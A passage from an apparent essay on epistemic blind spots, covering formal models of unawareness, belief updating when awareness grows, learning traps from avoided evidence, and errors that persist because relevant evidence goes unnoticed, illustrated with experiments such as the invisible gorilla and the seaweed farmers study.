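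His own model uses partial descriptions, such as "Ann plays up", which leaves Bob's move open until a more detailed description settles it. An agent is aware of an event if she can divide every description she can think of into a version in which the event holds and one in which it does not. When the dog is silent, Watson can think only of the description that leaves open whether the dog barked, so he cannot distinguish barking from not barking.

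Holliday also objects to a definition that Heifetz and colleagues use, which equates being unaware of something with not knowing it and not knowing that one doesn't know it. Suppose an investor is convinced that he knows a firm is profitable, but the firm is hiding its losses through fraud. He does not know that it is profitable, because it isn't, and he does not know that he does not know. Under this definition, he is unaware of the firm's profitability, even though he has a definite opinion about it. Holliday's model can describe him more accurately as aware of the question of whether the firm is profitable, wrong about the answer, and unaware of the kind of fraud that misled him.

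*Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2024) weakens necessitation instead. In some states, the agent considers no state possible, and the paper redefines knowledge so that she then knows nothing, not even Ω. This removes the contradiction, but in those states the agent is unaware of every event. Dekel and colleagues had already derived this outcome from monotonicity, which Rathke's model keeps. This outcome does not fit the shopkeeper, who knows her stock, her prices and her clerk but is unaware of one fault.

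### Knowing that something is missing

Under KU introspection, an agent can still know that there is something she is unaware of. Heifetz and colleagues remark that mathematicians are unaware of the techniques that will settle today's conjectures. A mathematician can know that she is missing such a technique without being able to describe it.

Some early formal models made it impossible for an agent to know that she is unaware of something. Fritz and Lederman show that she can know this in a model with only four states. In state 1, she cannot rule out any of the four. In each of the others, she knows which state she is in but lacks the concepts to distinguish two of the remaining states. In state 2 she cannot distinguish 3 from 4, in state 3 she cannot distinguish 2 from 4, and in state 4 she cannot distinguish 2 from 3. In state 1 she cannot make any of these distinctions. She is therefore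 unaware of something in every state, and in state 1 she knows that she is unaware of something.

There is still no particular event that she knows she is unaware of. She would have to be unaware of it in all four states, so it would have to separate states 2, 3 and 4 from one another. No event can do this, because an event divides states into only two groups, those inside it and those outside it, and at least two of the three must fall in the same group.

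The owner and the buyer of the firm have no such general knowledge. Each notices what the other has missed, but neither wonders what they might have missed themselves. If the owner wondered this, the buyer's offer would give him a reason to hesitate. Estimating how much credence he should reserve for possibilities he hasn't thought of is a separate problem.

### When a new possibility appears

Ordinary Bayesian updating gives no guidance to an agent who becomes aware of a new possibility, because it only moves credence between possibilities she already has in mind. For this case, Karni and Vierø (2010) propose in *Reverse Bayesianism* that the old possibilities keep their likelihoods relative to one another.

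Suppose a woman thinks her dog's cough comes from a bacterial infection (credence 0.6) or an allergy (0.4). She then reads about lungworm, a parasite she had never heard of, and gives it a credence of 0.2. Under reverse Bayesianism, she should multiply each of her old credences by 0.8, which gives 0.48 for an infection and 0.32 for an allergy and keeps an infection one and a half times as likely as an allergy. The name fits because this reverses an ordinary update. If a test later ruled out lungworm, she would divide both credences by 0.8 and return to 0.6 and 0.4.

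The rule does not determine how much credence the new possibility should get. One way to decide is to imagine having thought of it from the start. After five short evenings, the shopkeeper had a credence of 0.68 in theft and 0.32 in miscounting. When the accountant mentions the software, the shopkeeper decides that she would originally have given a software fault a credence of 0.1. If a fault would leave the till short every evening, redoing the calculation gives about 0.56 for a software fault, 0.30 for theft and 0.14 for miscounting. The new possibility does not change how well theft or miscounting explains the evidence, so theft is still about twice as likely as miscounting, as reverse Bayesianism requires.

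Thinking of a new possibility sometimes changes how likely the old ones should seem relative to each other, as the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson point out. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair and are not just good friends. Someone then suggests something he had not thought of, that they may be planning a surprise party for him. An affair should now seem less likely relative to friendship, although he has learned nothing new about where his partner went.

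To see why, suppose the man began with a credence of 0.05 in an affair and 0.95 in friendship. He thought a secret visit had a probability of 0.5 if there was an affair and 0.005 if there was not. Seeing the visit would raise his credence in an affair to 0.84. If thinking of a party makes him raise the probability of a visit without an affair from 0.005 to 0.05, the same calculation gives only 0.34. A defender of reverse Bayesianism could reply that the rule applies to the credences the man had before the visit, and that he then has to reconsider the evidence. That seems reasonable, but it means he cannot apply the rule directly to his current beliefs.

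Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later relax the rule differently, by allowing a discovery to rule out some of the old possibilities.

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) raises a problem that occurs even when the evidence stays the same. In its example, a guest hears someone singing in the shower of a flat that Bob shares with his landlord. She gives a credence of 0.5 to the landlord and 0.5 to Bob. As far as she knows, Bob is the only tenant, so she also gives 0.5 to "a tenant is singing". She then realises that there may be another tenant, and gives this person a credence of 0.2. If the landlord and Bob stay equally likely, they get 0.4 each, but "a tenant is singing" rises to 0.6. It is now more likely that a tenant is singing than that the landlord is, although the two were equally likely before, so the rule cannot hold for every pair of propositions.

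Mahtani's second case shows that the problem remains even if we apply the rule only to the more specific descriptions, such as "Bob", and let the general ones follow. Someone is about to toss a fair coin and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. She gives 0.5 to heads, to tails and to the lion landing face up. She then learns that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Her credence in heads and in tails should stay at 0.5, and her credence in the lion should drop, even though "tails" is the more general description. In both cases, the person starts out treating two descriptions as equivalent, so her old credences alone cannot determine which one to hold fixed.

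Mahtani argues that no plausible restriction of the rule gets all such cases right, and that the right credences depend partly on attitudes people are already disposed to have towards propositions they are unaware of. For instance, the person with the coin would have given tails a credence of 0.5 whatever picture was on that side. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) replies by dividing the change into two stages, in which the agent first revises the set of possibilities she can represent and then extends her beliefs to cover the revised set. On this view, philosophers need a theory of how the possibilities change before they can state a rule for the credences.

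In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that ordinary Bayesianism can still handle growing awareness, because becoming aware of something means drawing finer distinctions than before. The coin example fits this account well, since landing with Stonehenge face up is one way of landing tails. The lungworm example is harder to fit, unless the dog's owner had already given some credence to "neither an infection nor an allergy".

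Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, applies philosophers' arguments for Bayesian updating to cases where an agent becomes aware of a new possibility. The arguments all support the same rule for responding to new evidence, but they support different rules for responding to a new possibility. The case for any one of those rules is therefore weaker than the case for Bayesian updating.

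## Errors that survive because the agent avoids the evidence

Some agents can conceive of the truth but never learn it, because a false belief keeps them away from the evidence. Such a belief is a *learning trap*. *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024) gives the example of a diner who has a bad meal at the first Indonesian restaurant she tries and concludes that she dislikes Indonesian food. She then avoids it, so she never finds the Indonesian restaurant she would enjoy.

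### The hot stove effect

The simplest learning trap needs only one option whose results vary by chance. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. After a bad experience, a learner stops trying the option and learns nothing more about it, whereas after a good experience the learner carries on and finds out if the option is worse than it first seemed. Denrell writes in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that learners correct their overestimates but not their underestimates.

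An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an option pays +2 or −1 with equal chance, so that it gains 0.5 per try on average. A learner keeps trying it until her running total falls below zero, then gives it up for good. Let *p* be the chance that she ever gives it up. This can happen in two ways:

- She loses on the first try, which has a chance of 1/2. Her total is −1, so she quits at once.
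- She wins on the first try, which also has a chance of 1/2, and later quits. Her total is now 2, so it has to fall by three. It never falls by more than one at a time, so it must make three separate descents of one point. Each has the same chance as the descent from 0 to −1, which is *p*, so all three together have a chance of *p*³.

Therefore *p* = 1/2 + *p*³/2. The solutions between 0 and 1 are 1 and about 0.618. Because the option gains on average, the learner's total has some chance of never falling below zero, which rules out 1. So about 62% of learners abandon an option that is good on average, most of them after a single try. They have each lost a point overall, so the option looks bad to them. The other 38% keep going, and their average result approaches the true 0.5.

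Now suppose the option pays +1 or −2, losing 0.5 per try on average. A lucky start can make it look good, but anyone who keeps trying it will eventually see their total fall below zero. In the long run, nobody overrates the bad option, while most people underrate the good one.

Denrell shows that the bias remains when learners try a disappointing option less often instead of giving it up. Even among Bayesian learners, most end up underestimating the option.

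Denrell and March use the effect to offer another explanation for why a person or an organisation may seem to dislike risk or resist change. A risky option is more likely than a safe one to give a bad result early on, so a learner with no dislike of risk may still come to avoid it.

### A trap without bad luck

Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, studied a trap that can arise even when an option's results never vary. Their participants saw cartoon insects, one at a time, that differed in features such as their wings and stripes. Approaching an insect won or lost money. Avoiding it had no effect on the participant's earnings, but also gave no information. Two features together determined which insects were dangerous. Suppose, for example, that only bees with both spots and antennae sting:

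| Bee | Result of approaching it | What a learner who avoids all spotted bees does |
|---|---|---|
| Spots and antennae | Sting | Avoids it and is right to |
| Spots, no antennae | Honey | Avoids it and misses the honey |
| Stripes and antennae | Honey | Approaches it |
| Stripes, no antennae | Honey | Approaches it |

Suppose only bees with both spots and antennae sting. A learner who gets stung once may decide to avoid every spotted bee. After that she never gets stung, and every bee she approaches gives honey, just as she expects. Only a spotted bee without antennae could show her that her rule is too broad, and she never approaches one. According to Budiono and colleagues, about 20% of Rich and Gureckis's participants learned the full rule, while about 45% settled on a rule that used only one feature.

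*The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) had already linked this kind of trap to selective attention, people's tendency to sort things by only some of their features. Selective attention usually makes learning easier, but here it combines with avoidance to keep a mistake from being corrected. Avoidance seems essential to the trap. In *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2023), half of the 214 participants saw the result for every bee, including those they avoided. Few of them settled on a one-feature rule, so the full rule was not simply too hard to learn.

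Rich and Gureckis tried several ways of making people attend to more features. They gave individual insects distinctive features, made the results partly random, and hid some of the features. None of these changes reduced the number of trapped learners. Hayes, Young and colleagues note in *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning* that some of them made people worse at learning any rule. A later group had more success by regularly showing learners how their earnings compared with the best possible earnings, from which learners could tell that they were missing something, but not what it was.

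### Learning from someone else's choices

Outside the laboratory, people can also see what others do. The diner might reconsider if a friend kept going to Indonesian restaurants. Budiono and colleagues tested this idea by having participants choose whether to approach bees that varied in four features. Approaching a friendly bee earned 1 point, and approaching a dangerous one lost 5. Participants learned alone for 64 trials, then took a test without feedback. In a second learning phase, some of them also saw after each choice whether a partner had approached the same bee, but not what happened to the partner. A final test showed which rule participants now followed.

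A learner who avoids all spotted bees could get help from a partner who knows the full rule, or from one who has fallen into a different trap and avoids all bees with antennae. Both partners approach spotted bees without antennae.

In the first experiment, 176 people took part in pairs. Only seven trapped learners happened to have a partner who knew the full rule, and one of the seven escaped. That sample is too small to support a conclusion. The second experiment, with 184 people, used computer programs as partners. A third of the 25 trapped learners who watched a program follow the full rule then learned it themselves, compared with none of the 19 who continued alone. Among those who watched a program follow the other one-feature rule, fewer than one in ten learned the full rule. Participants were watching their partners, since more than 90% of them missed at most one of 12 questions about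 what their partner had just done.

The third experiment, with 192 people, added a written description of the partner's rule. With this description, 80% of trapped learners escaped if their partner followed the full rule, and just over 30% did if their partner followed the other one-feature rule. More than 15% of those who read the other one-feature rule adopted it, which left them in a different trap.

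To correct her error, a learner has to work out what her partner is doing, realise that she has probably been avoiding safe bees, and risk a sting to check. She may also think a partner with the other one-feature rule is incompetent, because he avoids half of the bees she knows are safe.

Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025), in *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*, report five experiments in which some learners again escaped after watching a partner. Most remained trapped even when the partner followed the full rule, mainly because they had trouble working out what that rule was. In the fifth experiment, according to the project's data and code repository, *Social Escape from Learning Traps*, participants also had to predict their partner's choices, which measured whether they had worked out the rule. Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025), in *How does social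 learning affect trapped learners?*, add that trapped learners who correctly inferred the full rule almost always adopted it, so distrust was not the problem. People who can infer a partner's rule may be better learners in general, but those who simply read the rule also escaped at a high rate, which supports the view that the main obstacle was inferring it.

Hayes and colleagues had participants watch 32 of another player's choices without making any of their own in between. Nearly 40% of trapped learners escaped after watching a player who used the full rule, and around 30% after watching one who used the other one-feature rule. Hayes and colleagues suggest that an unbroken run of choices makes the rule easier to see. But their bees also varied in only three features, and a sting took away 3 points rather than 5, so the rule was simpler and testing it risked fewer points. Participants who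 already knew the full rule mostly kept it whatever they watched, which suggests that people were not just copying.

### Children explore more than adults

Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, turned the task into a game with 16 blocks, each with spots or stripes in black or white. Blocks called "zaffs" made a machine show a happy face and earned the player a sticker. Any other block lost the player two stickers. All the blocks were zaffs except those with one combination of pattern and colour, such as white stripes.

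In the main comparison, 64 children aged four to seven and 45 adults decided whether to put each block on the machine. The adults played online for stars worth a little money. Four- and five-year-olds tried 89% of the zaffs, six- and seven-year-olds 77%, and adults 70%. At the end, children in both age groups were more likely than adults to know which combinations were zaffs.

Liquin and Gopnik had participants guess whether each of the first four blocks was a zaff before seeing the result, and found no clear difference in optimism between the children and the adults. But the youngest children tried about 76% of the blocks they expected to lose stickers on, compared with just under 30% for the older children and 6% for adults.

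Another experiment controlled what participants saw. When they saw results for all four combinations, 59% of four- and five-year-olds and 43% of adults learned the full rule. When they saw only three, as adults typically do when they choose for themselves, only 16% of children and 6% of adults learned it. Those three combinations fit both the full rule and a simpler one-feature rule, so the adults who chose the simpler rule had read their evidence correctly but lacked the one result that would have shown the rule was wrong.

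The comparison between age groups has some weaknesses. The children could look back at the blocks they had already tried, sorted into zaffs and non-zaffs, while the adults had to rely on memory. The children's advantage was also no longer clear when the blocks were a new colour. Exploration also reduced the children's rewards. The youngest finished with 8.75 stickers on average, while the adults finished with 11.16 stars.

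### Traps and stereotypes

People choose whom they deal with, so they can also avoid evidence about each other. Allidina and Cunningham's *Avoidance begets avoidance* (2021) offers a computational account of why negative stereotypes persist. Budiono and colleagues list it among the experiments that establish learning traps.

*Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) shows that false beliefs about groups can arise even when every group treats people equally well. In the first experiment, 399 participants visited an imaginary city and dealt with members of four invented groups over 40 rounds. In the key condition, members of every group helped 90% of the time. Participants who chose their own helpers went to their favourite group 22 times on average and to their least favourite five times. They estimated that members of the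 four groups would help 86, 67, 57 and 42 times out of 100.

Other participants met ten members of each group, and their estimates were 93, 88, 83 and 76. The spread was much wider among people who chose for themselves. That difference is the important result, because sorting each person's groups before averaging creates some spread by itself.

A second experiment, with 2,005 participants, found the same effect, but smaller. Some participants only watched a replay of another participant's choices and results, and their estimates were slightly more uneven than those of the people who chose. The uneven sample therefore seems to cause the false impression, whether or not the person selected it.

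In *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, Bai, Griffiths and Fiske had 1,310 people either recommend members of invented groups for 20 kinds of job or watch someone else recommend them at random. Those who made their own recommendations came to see larger differences between the groups in trustworthiness and competence, although members of every group were equally likely to succeed. In a follow-up with 807 people, the researchers paid a bonus for trying neglected groups, lowered every group's success rate, or made some groups unavailable at random. Each change made people's choices more varied and their impressions of the groups more alike, though the effect on impressions was smaller. The experiments show that selective experience can create a stereotype by itself, but they don't measure how much it contributes to real stereotypes, which people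 also learn from each other.

### When avoidance makes sense

Avoiding the evidence can be reasonable, because a test can harm the agent and its result is useful only if she has time to act on it. Suppose a learner who avoids all spotted bees believes with probability *q* that those without antennae are safe. If she approaches one, she gains 1 point if they are safe and loses 5 if they are not. If they are safe, she can also gain a point from each of the *n* similar bees still to come. On average, she gains by testing when *q*(1 + *n*) is greater than 5(1 − *q*), or when *q* is greater than 5/(*n* + 6).

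For the last such bee, she would need to be more than 83% confident that it was safe. For the first bee in the second learning phase of Budiono and colleagues' experiments, 24% confidence would have been enough, because about 15 more would follow. A trapped learner who had considered the possibility and thought it even moderately likely should therefore have tested it. Liquin and Gopnik's game, by contrast, had only four blocks of each combination, so the children had little time to benefit from what they learned.

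Sometimes an agent loses nothing by staying ignorant. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths also simulated agents that chose each group with a probability equal to their credence that it was the best, a standard strategy for maximizing long-run earnings. These agents formed false impressions too, but an agent that kept returning to the first good group lost no earnings, because all the groups were equally helpful.

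When a false impression would be harmful, the agent can reduce the risk by deciding beforehand how much evidence to collect. If the learner in the hot stove example tries the good option ten times before she applies her rule, her chance of ever abandoning that option falls from 62% to about 24%. If the option is the bad one, those ten tries leave her 5 points worse off on average.

### When a trap is a blind spot

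Some learning traps don't meet both conditions for an epistemic blind spot. A diner who has tried only one Indonesian restaurant and can't be bothered to try another may be wrong about the food, but she knows how little she has to go on. Similarly, the simulated agents had low estimates for the groups they had rarely met, but they were less certain of those estimates, and this uncertainty affected their choices.

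People who settled on a one-feature rule in the insect task usually had a blind spot. Budiono and colleagues report that they were typically convinced they had mastered the task. In Lee and colleagues' version, they earned 8 points in each block of trials when they could have earned 12. Hayes and colleagues predict that people with a one-feature rule will be less confident than people with the full rule, so some of them may notice the gap in their knowledge.

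The participants who misjudged the invented groups lost no points for it, so at first they didn't need accurate beliefs about them. They would need them if their favourite group left the city, or if a friend asked them which people to trust. The neglected groups would lose opportunities straight away, but the agent with the false belief would not bear that harm.

A general warning may not remove the blind spot. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the rule changed partway through. For example, two-legged bees with single wings might become safe while those with double wings became dangerous. Someone who avoided all two-legged bees would see no difference. In the first experiment, 21 people followed a one-feature rule that hid the change. None noticed it, and 19 still followed their rule at the end. Lee and colleagues suggest that these people had learned to ignore the other feature, but avoidance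 is enough to explain the result, because nothing had changed among the bees they approached.

In the second experiment, Lee and colleagues told all 102 participants beforehand that the rule might change once. The warning helped people who already knew the full rule learn the new one. But among those whose one-feature rule hid the change, only one person noticed it, and 93% kept a one-feature rule to the end. They knew the rule might change, but they could only find out whether it had by approaching a bee they expected to sting them.

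## Errors that survive because the evidence goes unnoticed

In a learning trap, the agent never gets the evidence that would correct her. Other errors survive even though the agent has the evidence, because her model of the world makes it look irrelevant. The shopkeeper who suspects her clerk is an example. The till's software books some card payments as cash, so her bank receives more in card payments each month than the till's records show. She has both figures but sees no reason to compare them, because neither theft nor miscounted cash would affect card payments. She studies the clerk's shifts instead.

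Nobody can examine everything, so people examine what they think might matter. They have to judge what might matter using the same model that may be wrong.

### The unseen gorilla

Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in our midst*, showed how much people can miss while they look for something else. Observers watched a 75-second video of two teams of three, one in white shirts and one in black, each passing its own basketball, and counted one team's passes. Partway through, a woman with an open umbrella or a woman in a gorilla costume walked through the players for five seconds. Simons and Chabris then asked a series of questions, ending with whether the observer had seen the gorilla or the umbrella. Of the 192 observers, 46% had missed it.

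In half of the videos, the figures were transparent and seemed to pass through each other, which made them harder to see. But even with ordinary filming, a third of observers missed the event. In another version, the gorilla stopped among the players, faced the camera and thumped its chest, but only 6 of 12 new observers noticed it.

Which team people watched affected whether they noticed the gorilla. It was black, and 58% of those counting the black team's passes noticed it, compared with 27% of those counting the white team's. The woman with the umbrella wore pale colours unlike either team's, and observers of both teams noticed her about equally often. Simons and Chabris conclude that people are more likely to notice an unexpected thing if it resembles what they are attending to, but they add that its difference from what people are ignoring could explain the result instead.

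People may still take in some information about an object they miss. Young's *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?* (2024) describes newer work that found signs of awareness in people who had not knowingly seen an object. Simons's *But Did You See the Gorilla?* describes a 2010 sequel in which viewers who were watching for the gorilla still missed other unexpected events.

These observers had a demanding task and a single chance to see the gorilla. Someone who sees the same kind of evidence every season for years might be expected to do better.

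### Learning through noticing

Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014), in *Learning Through Noticing*, explain why long experience may not help. Their model describes a farmer who plants many plots in each of two seasons and has to choose the level of many inputs, such as the size of the seedlings and the distance between them. It has four main assumptions:

1. For each input, the farmer starts with some probability, above 0 and below 1, that it affects his profit at all.
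2. Attending to an input costs him a little time and effort each season, so he does it only if he expects the benefit to exceed the cost.
3. If he doesn't attend to an input, its level varies at random from plot to plot.
4. In the second season, he remembers how much each plot yielded, but not the level of any input he ignored.

In every other respect he is an ideal Bayesian reasoner. If attention took no effort, he would find the best level of every input in the first season and use it in the second. If it takes any effort, he may ignore an input that matters.

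Suppose a farmer must spend 1 dollar a season to attend to seedling size and thinks there is only a 0.5% chance that size matters. If it does matter, he expects the best size to earn him 100 dollars more than a random size. To benefit, he would have to spend a dollar this season to find the best size and another dollar next season to use it. His expected gain next season is 0.005 × (100 − 1), or about 50 cents, which is less than the dollar he would spend now. So he ignores seedling size.

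Suppose that size does matter, and that the best size would earn him 10,000 dollars more. He still ignores it, because his decision depends on how much he expects size to matter. Reducing the effort of paying attention does not remove the problem, since a farmer who thought size less likely to matter would still ignore it. Hanna and colleagues prove that the loss has no upper limit, however little effort attention takes. Standard economic models of "rational inattention" rule out such losses by assuming that people already know what is worth attending to. In those models, the loss from ignoring something is never greater than the value of the effort saved.

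The farmer already has the data he needs, because he unknowingly runs an experiment every season by letting seedling size vary. If someone told him which size had produced the highest average yield on his own plots, he would choose correctly from then on. The diner who avoids Indonesian restaurants, by contrast, has no data that anyone could summarise for her.

The farmer knows about seedling size but thinks it almost certainly doesn't matter. Hanna and colleagues compare him to the doctors who dismissed hand-washing long after others had suggested that it might prevent deaths in childbirth. Only the germ theory of disease gave those doctors a reason to take the idea seriously.

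Past experience can also direct attention to the wrong things. Hanna and colleagues describe farmers in northern India who replaced their bullocks with tractors. The farmers didn't clean the air filters or change the oil filters, but they put blankets over the hoods in cold weather, which can make an engine overheat. They may have been caring for the tractors as they had cared for the bullocks, which needed protection from the cold and had no filters to maintain.

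### The seaweed farmers

The model predicts that people will make lasting mistakes mainly about the parts of their work that they cannot describe. Hanna and colleagues tested this prediction in Nusa Penida, a district of Indonesia where people have farmed seaweed since the early 1980s. The farmers cut the last harvest into pieces called pods, tie them to lines in shallow water, and harvest them after 35 to 40 days.

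The researchers surveyed 489 farmers, who had about 18 years' experience on average. Only 1% or 2% could not answer questions about the length of their lines, the distance between lines or the best distance between pods. But 86% could not say how large their pods were, and 87% would not guess the best size. One possible reason is that farmers can still see the spacing at harvest, but by then the pods have long outgrown their original size.

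The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 of these farmers, with around 300 pods per farmer. In one group of 65, each farmer cut pods as usual, and the researchers sorted them into small, medium and large. In the other group of 52, the researchers tried a wider range of sizes and also compared two spacings. They used the results to predict how much each farmer's income would rise with the best size:

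| Change in pod size | Median predicted rise in income | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| From the farmer's average size to the best of the sizes he already used | 7% | 3% to 14% |
| From the worst to the best of the sizes he already used | 23% | 19% to 28% |
| From the farmer's average size to the best in a wider range | 38% | 24% to 59% |

The farmers had done much better with spacing, which they did notice. Most left about 15 centimetres between pods, and this worked better than 20 centimetres for 80% of those tested.

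The farmers helped with the trials and saw all the raw results, but after the next planting, neither their methods nor the size of their pods had changed significantly relative to a control group. The researchers then gave each farmer a simple table of the results from his own plot and talked him through it. Two months later, the share of trial farmers who reported changing their methods had risen by about 16 percentage points relative to the control group, in which 11% reported a change. Their pods had grown by about 7 grams relative to the control group's, from a starting average of about 106 grams.

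The evidence for these changes varies in strength. The 7-gram increase is only weakly significant, and it loses significance when the analysis compares each farmer with himself (p = 0.14, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 14% of the time). For pod size, there is clearer evidence that farmers responded more after the summary than before it (p = 0.003 or 0.015, depending on the method), but for reported changes the corresponding difference is not significant. The increase in pod size came mostly from the farmers whose own pods had been sorted. Those who tried the wider range had more to gain but hardly changed their average size. But the average is a crude measure here, because the trials showed that some farmers should use smaller pods.

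Hanna and colleagues call the income figures suggestive because they did not measure later incomes or harvests. The predictions assume prices stay the same and farmers change nothing else. The larger gain from the wider range suggests the farmers had also experimented too little, which inattention alone does not explain. Because the farmers knew they would get the results later, they had less reason to study the trial as it happened.

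Other explanations fit the results less well. If farmers had thought cutting pods to size was too much work, the summary should not have changed what they did. If they had been unable to do the calculations, they should have struggled with spacing too. They could probably feel the differences in size, since a farmer's large pods weighed about 39 grams more than his small ones, and people can detect a 2% difference in weight. Some farmers may have followed the researchers' recommendation, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole effect, because only about 10% had said beforehand that they would change their methods on the advice of a charity, the government or a friend, while about 40% said they would do so after seeing results from other plots.

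Most of these farmers readily admitted that they didn't know their pod size, but they still had an epistemic blind spot because they didn't realize they needed to know it.

### Which errors go unnoticed

The farmer in the model gives the truth a small probability. In *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023) study when people who give the truth no probability at all will discover that something is wrong. The paper's other assumptions make discovery easy. All the data are available whatever the person does, so she can't fall into a learning trap, and attention takes almost no effort. She ignores information only when her model implies that it could not improve her decisions.

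The test compares the probability that the agent's model assigns to everything she has noticed with the probability that the true model assigns to it. If the first can become vanishingly small relative to the second over time, she will eventually realise that her model is wrong. Otherwise the error has *attentional stability*, meaning she never discovers it because the data that would reveal it seem irrelevant to her.

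Suppose a woman often takes a medicine for colds. She is certain that she recovers quickly from 20% of colds without it, but she doesn't know how well it works. In fact, she recovers quickly from 50% of colds whether she takes it or not. She tracks the colds she treats, finds that half of them end quickly, and concludes that the medicine raises her chance of a quick recovery by 30 percentage points. If that is worth the price to her, she will keep buying the medicine indefinitely.

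Suppose she also sees how an acquaintance recovers without the medicine. Out of 100 untreated colds, she would expect about 20 to end quickly, but about 50 would. Counting them would show her that she was wrong, but she doesn't because she thinks she already knows the answer. Her error is attentionally stable because she has noticed only that treated colds end quickly half the time, which her model always allowed for.

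A man who believes in a miracle cure for baldness is more likely to find out that he is wrong than the woman, whose purchases never look strange to her because colds always end. Suppose he thinks the cure has at least a 10% chance of working each month. He should then expect to stop needing it within a few years, with at most a 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%, chance of still needing it after five. But the cure never works, so he is certain to still need it. He can notice this without keeping records, because he is still buying the cure long after he expected to stop.

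How much an error harms a person doesn't determine whether she will discover it. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues prove that for any model that gives the truth no probability, there is some situation in which the model is both harmful and attentionally stable. As in the farmer's case, the true value of the evidence doesn't affect the person's decision to ignore it.

### Coarse and fine categories

A small error can be easier to discover than a large one. A patient who is certain that nobody recovers quickly without medicine has no reason to check, but one who thinks the chance is either 1/8 or 1/4 may count how often people do, to find out which is right. If the true chance is 1/2, the count will show that both estimates are wrong.

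This helps to explain why categories that are too coarse tend to outlast categories that are too fine. People who make a false distinction collect the data that can refute it. For example, a doctor who wrongly suspects that a drug works better for some blood types than for others would record her patients' blood types and results, and the records would show no difference. But a doctor who prescribes antibiotics for every infection has no reason to compare bacterial infections, which antibiotics can treat, with viral ones, which they can't, and so doesn't collect the data that would show the difference.

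Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues suggest that this is why researchers often equate thinking in categories with thinking too coarsely. People could also sort the world too finely, but they would be more likely to discover that mistake. The argument applies only to people who are unsure how much a distinction matters and have a reason to find out. An astrologer who is certain of the differences between the twelve star signs has no more reason to check them than the woman has to count untreated colds, so some needless distinctions can persist.

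### Why newcomers catch mistakes

The same reasoning explains how a newcomer can find a mistake that an expert has missed, even if the newcomer starts out making the same mistake and knows less about everything else.

Suppose the owner of a bagel shop correctly believes that she faces strong competition. She is certain that half of her customers would buy a bagel at 1 dollar and only 20% would at 2 dollars. She therefore charges 1 dollar, which brings in 50 cents per customer, rather than the 40 cents she expects at 2 dollars. In fact, 40% would buy at 2 dollars, which would bring in 80 cents per customer. Her records could show her this, because she has sometimes charged 2 dollars when flour was expensive, but she sees no reason to look at them.

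The owner hires a consultant who agrees with her about what happens under strong competition but doesn't know how strong the competition is. He thinks that if it is weak, 60% of customers would buy at 2 dollars, and she should charge that. To find out, he checks her records and sees that 40% bought at that price. This figure doesn't match what he expected under either strong or weak competition, so he realises that something is wrong with both predictions. He discovers the owner's mistake while checking whether competition is weak, which she already knew it wasn't.

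This advantage depends on the newcomer having to work things out. If the owner had told the consultant at the start that competition was strong, he would have had no reason to open the records. Delegating a decision can also remove the reason to examine the evidence. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues give the example of a taxi app that sets prices with an algorithm. Demand drops sharply when a fare rises from $14.99 to $15, but the algorithm models demand as changing smoothly. Managers who follow its recommendations never have to look at the data that would reveal the drop.

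### Learning more by starting with less

*Mental Models and Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2024) tested whether knowing more at the start can make people learn less. In the experiment, 128 students estimated the chance that a project was a success after it tested positive. Of 100 projects, 15 were successes, and the test gave the right result 80% of the time. It would therefore be positive for 12 of the 15 successes and 17 of the 85 failures, so the correct answer is 12 out of 29, or about 41%. Many people say 80% because they ignore how rare successes are, a mistake called *base-rate neglect*.

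Half of the students knew both figures, and the other half knew neither. All repeated the task for 200 rounds. After each round they learned whether the project had succeeded, and the screen listed all past results. The informed students could have given the right answer immediately, but 56% started with the answer that ignores the base rate. After 200 rounds, the informed students' average estimate had fallen from 64% to 54%. The uninformed students' average had fallen from 60% to 46%, significantly closer to the correct answer. The informed students who had not started by ignoring the base rate ended with about the same estimates as the uninformed ones.

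Esponda and colleagues then varied the experiment to find out why:

- When they told informed students after the first round that their answer was wrong, the average estimate after 200 rounds was 43%. These students were therefore able to learn from the results.
- When they let students fix their answer early and stop seeing results, only about half of the informed students chose to see more than 20 rounds, compared with 94% of the uninformed ones.
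- When they summarised the past results in a table, as Hanna and colleagues had done for the farmers, the averages were 44% for informed students and 41% for uninformed ones.

These results support the idea that a confident false answer makes people ignore evidence, but inattention explains only part of the difference. Esponda and colleagues estimate that about half of it arose because informed students paid less attention to the results, and the other half because they were more confident in their first answers and so changed them less in response to the results they did take in.

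Bordalo (2025), in *Discussion of "Limits of Learning"*, suggests that people neglect the base rate because they mistake the problem for one of a different kind. They would then attend to features that matter in that kind of problem and neglect the ones that matter here. This proposed explanation concerns how the mistake begins, so it is compatible with the evidence that confidence and inattention make it persist.

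Starting with less information also had a drawback. When Esponda and colleagues changed the figures and told everyone the new ones, the students informed from the start did better than the others, though many still neglected the base rate. They seem to have learned something about why their first answers were wrong. But in a related experiment, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (*Mental Models and Transfer Learning*, 2023) used feedback to teach people to raise their estimates after a positive signal and lower them after a negative one, and only half of those who learned this still did it when the figures changed.

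### Would a large mismatch be noticed anyway?

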